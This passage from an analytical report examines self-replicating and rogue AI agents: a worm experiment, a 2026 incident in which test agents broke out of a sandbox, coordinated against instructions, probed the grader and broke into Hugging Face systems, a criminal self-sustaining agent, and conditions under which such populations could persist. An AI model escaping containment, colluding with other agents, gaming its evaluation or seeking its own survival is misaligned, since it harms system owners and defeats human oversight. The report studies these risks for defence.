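Only 44% of individual attacks gained full control of the target, mostly because the small model made mistakes in its attack code. The outbreak continued when a copy failed, because other copies kept trying the same machine in new ways. Once the worm had control, ready-made installation tools helped it copy itself in 88% of cases. The worm took about five days to reach half the network.

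Five days would give an alert company plenty of time to respond. The worm did not hide its activity and left clear traces, including regular signals to unusual network ports and the use of the same stolen passwords on machine after machine. The researchers also left out antivirus programs, active firewalls and internal barriers between machines, but few real networks lack all these protections throughout.

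The researchers say their worm has no single point of control. That is true of its software, but only five of the 33 machines were meant to have chips that could run the model. If a company with the same network layout cleaned those five, the other copies would have no way to run the model unless they found computing power elsewhere. Guan and colleagues note that a future worm could steal access to commercial models or rented servers, and criminals have already built an agent to do much the same.

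### The break-in at Hugging Face

OpenAI's agents got into real servers in July 2026 without anyone telling them to. OpenAI was testing their hacking skills in a sealed environment. AND Magazine, drawing on OpenAI's account, reports that the agents found a way to communicate through an internal software service, then exploited a flaw in it to reach the internet. They collected exposed passwords belonging to users of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models, and used them to break into parts of its live systems between 11 and 13 July. OpenAI did not notice until 19 July.

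The agents were supposed to work separately, but 1,206 of them exchanged more than 70,000 messages, and about 700 joined the attack to get a good score on the test. According to War on the Rocks' *Humanity's Promethean Gap with AI*, some planted hidden tripwires to learn how the grading worked, even though this could end their own runs. Others refused to take part, and one called the plan "clearly infrastructure hacking".

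This incident shows that a group of agents can gain access to other people's machines through a chain of steps that no person planned, and that a leading developer can miss such an attack for days, which makes quick removal less certain. But the agents had no bills to pay, and their models ran on OpenAI's own computers, so the company could stop them by ending the test. Attackers who release a system on purpose would try to remove that dependence.

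In *Clarifying types of rogue AI activity*, Sourbut (2026) uses the incident to distinguish four things people often call "going rogue". Breaking into other systems and breaking out of a test environment have both happened, but full escape and infiltration of an organisation from within were still hypothetical when he wrote in October.

The other incidents of the summer fit his distinction. Advisor Perspectives' *Rogue AI Is a Scary But Fixable Problem* (2026) mentions a Meta model that broke into an outside service after Meta accidentally gave it internet access, and three cases in which Claude got into outside systems. AISI also recorded several agents taking sustained, unauthorised action against real people and organisations. Developers can fix a mistaken internet connection, but that helps little against people who connect their system deliberately.

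AISI's simulated networks, including the one on which GLM-5.2 stalled, test a skill that a released system would need to reach servers with powerful chips. Steady progress on these tests would make it easier for attackers' agents to reach such servers. The tests measure how far an agent gets, but they don't measure whether it can keep using the chips for months while the owner investigates slow computers and unexpected bills.

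### No confirmed case by December 2026

By early December, no AI system appears to have been publicly confirmed to survive on its own after release. Confirmation would require independent evidence that a system had paid for or stolen its own computing power, repaired itself and replaced lost copies for months without human help. In October, Anthropic said that no fully autonomous rogue replicator existed, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic warns small AI models may soon self-replicate on smart home devices*.

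The criminal agent that Symantec caught with its decoy comes closest to such a system in design. It looks for unprotected AI services and leaked access keys, then uses them to run its next attacks at the victims' expense. It can also reinfect machines that their owners have cleaned. TechRadar's *Rogue AI agent engages 'Skynet mode' to search the internet* quotes Symantec as saying that these features "point to a design meant to sustain itself".

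It is still unknown whether the design works, and Symantec doesn't say how many victims the agent has had. Symantec's decoy received over 127,000 outside requests, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Symantec Uncovers AI Agent Hijacking Models for Autonomous Attacks*, but that total includes all visitors, so it doesn't measure how far this agent has spread.

When Conway's developers launched the platform in February 2026, they said they had built AI that could pay for its own existence, reproduce and evolve without people. Digi24's *Agenții AI care scapă de sub control* describes a report in which Ben Hayum of the Center for a New American Security, a Washington research institute, discusses Conway. He says that agents' abilities were still limited at the time but have advanced considerably since. The developers' claim shows that some people want to build self-sustaining AI openly, without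 a criminal motive, but it doesn't establish that any of their agents has survived unaided.

The lack of a confirmed case is decent evidence that no large, easily noticed population of such systems exists. It is much weaker evidence against a small population that does legitimate work or hides among ordinary criminals. If a system earned money online under a stolen identity, its customers would have little reason to suspect it was an AI, and the first people to notice something wrong might mistake it for an ordinary fraudster.

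### Clean-up, persistence or growth

The easiest outcome to produce is a temporary outbreak, in which the system spreads for a while before defenders remove copies faster than it makes them. It can still do serious damage in that time. WannaCry encrypted hundreds of thousands of computers within days and disrupted Britain's National Health Service before defenders contained it. Attackers could probably cause an outbreak of this kind with the open-weight models of late 2026, if they accepted a short-lived system and chose poorly defended targets.

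A persistent criminal population has to keep *b* at or above *d* for years. It needs a steady supply of vulnerable machines or a reliable income, ways to replace closed accounts, and enough variety among its copies that one patch or detection rule doesn't remove them all. It also has to avoid doing so much damage that governments coordinate against it. Existing botnets meet several of these conditions, but people run them. It is unproven whether a system could manage without those people, because it would have to notice when a method has stopped working and find a new one.

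Hayum distinguishes the summer's runaway agents, which he calls "persistent", from "sovereign" agents that pursue their own survival indefinitely. An agent might become sovereign because its task never ends, because it concludes that surviving is the best way to do its job, or because someone tells it to survive. Attackers could simply give it that instruction. Hayum recommends that developers and government agencies test for such behaviour in secure environments, and that the United States prepare to limit what sovereign agents can do if prevention fails.

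No system has yet passed even a public test lasting months, so Hyperdimensional's *on the loose* goes beyond the evidence when it calls self-sustaining agents inevitable. But if many people keep trying with better models, defenders will need to succeed far more often than attackers do. Hyperdimensional also argues that banning open-weight models wouldn't prevent such agents, and suggests that more open models might help people defend themselves. Anthropic's researchers recommend making devices harder to infect while also preparing for a world in which replicators persist.

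A population that grows in ability needs everything a persistent one does, plus a way to improve. Training a frontier model would cost far more than it could afford. The largest run of late 2026 has an estimated cost of $7 billion to $11 billion, which even North Korea's cryptocurrency takings would need seven to eighteen years to cover. Fine-tuning is affordable, but no experiment has shown AI systems improving themselves that way for long without researchers.

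An AI population could improve more easily by switching to newer open-weight models than by doing its own research. One that barely survived in 2027 could become much more capable by 2029 this way. Defenders would also have better models by then, including closed ones the population could not download. The population would grow more dangerous if unpatched machines and slow investigations held defenders back more than better models helped them.
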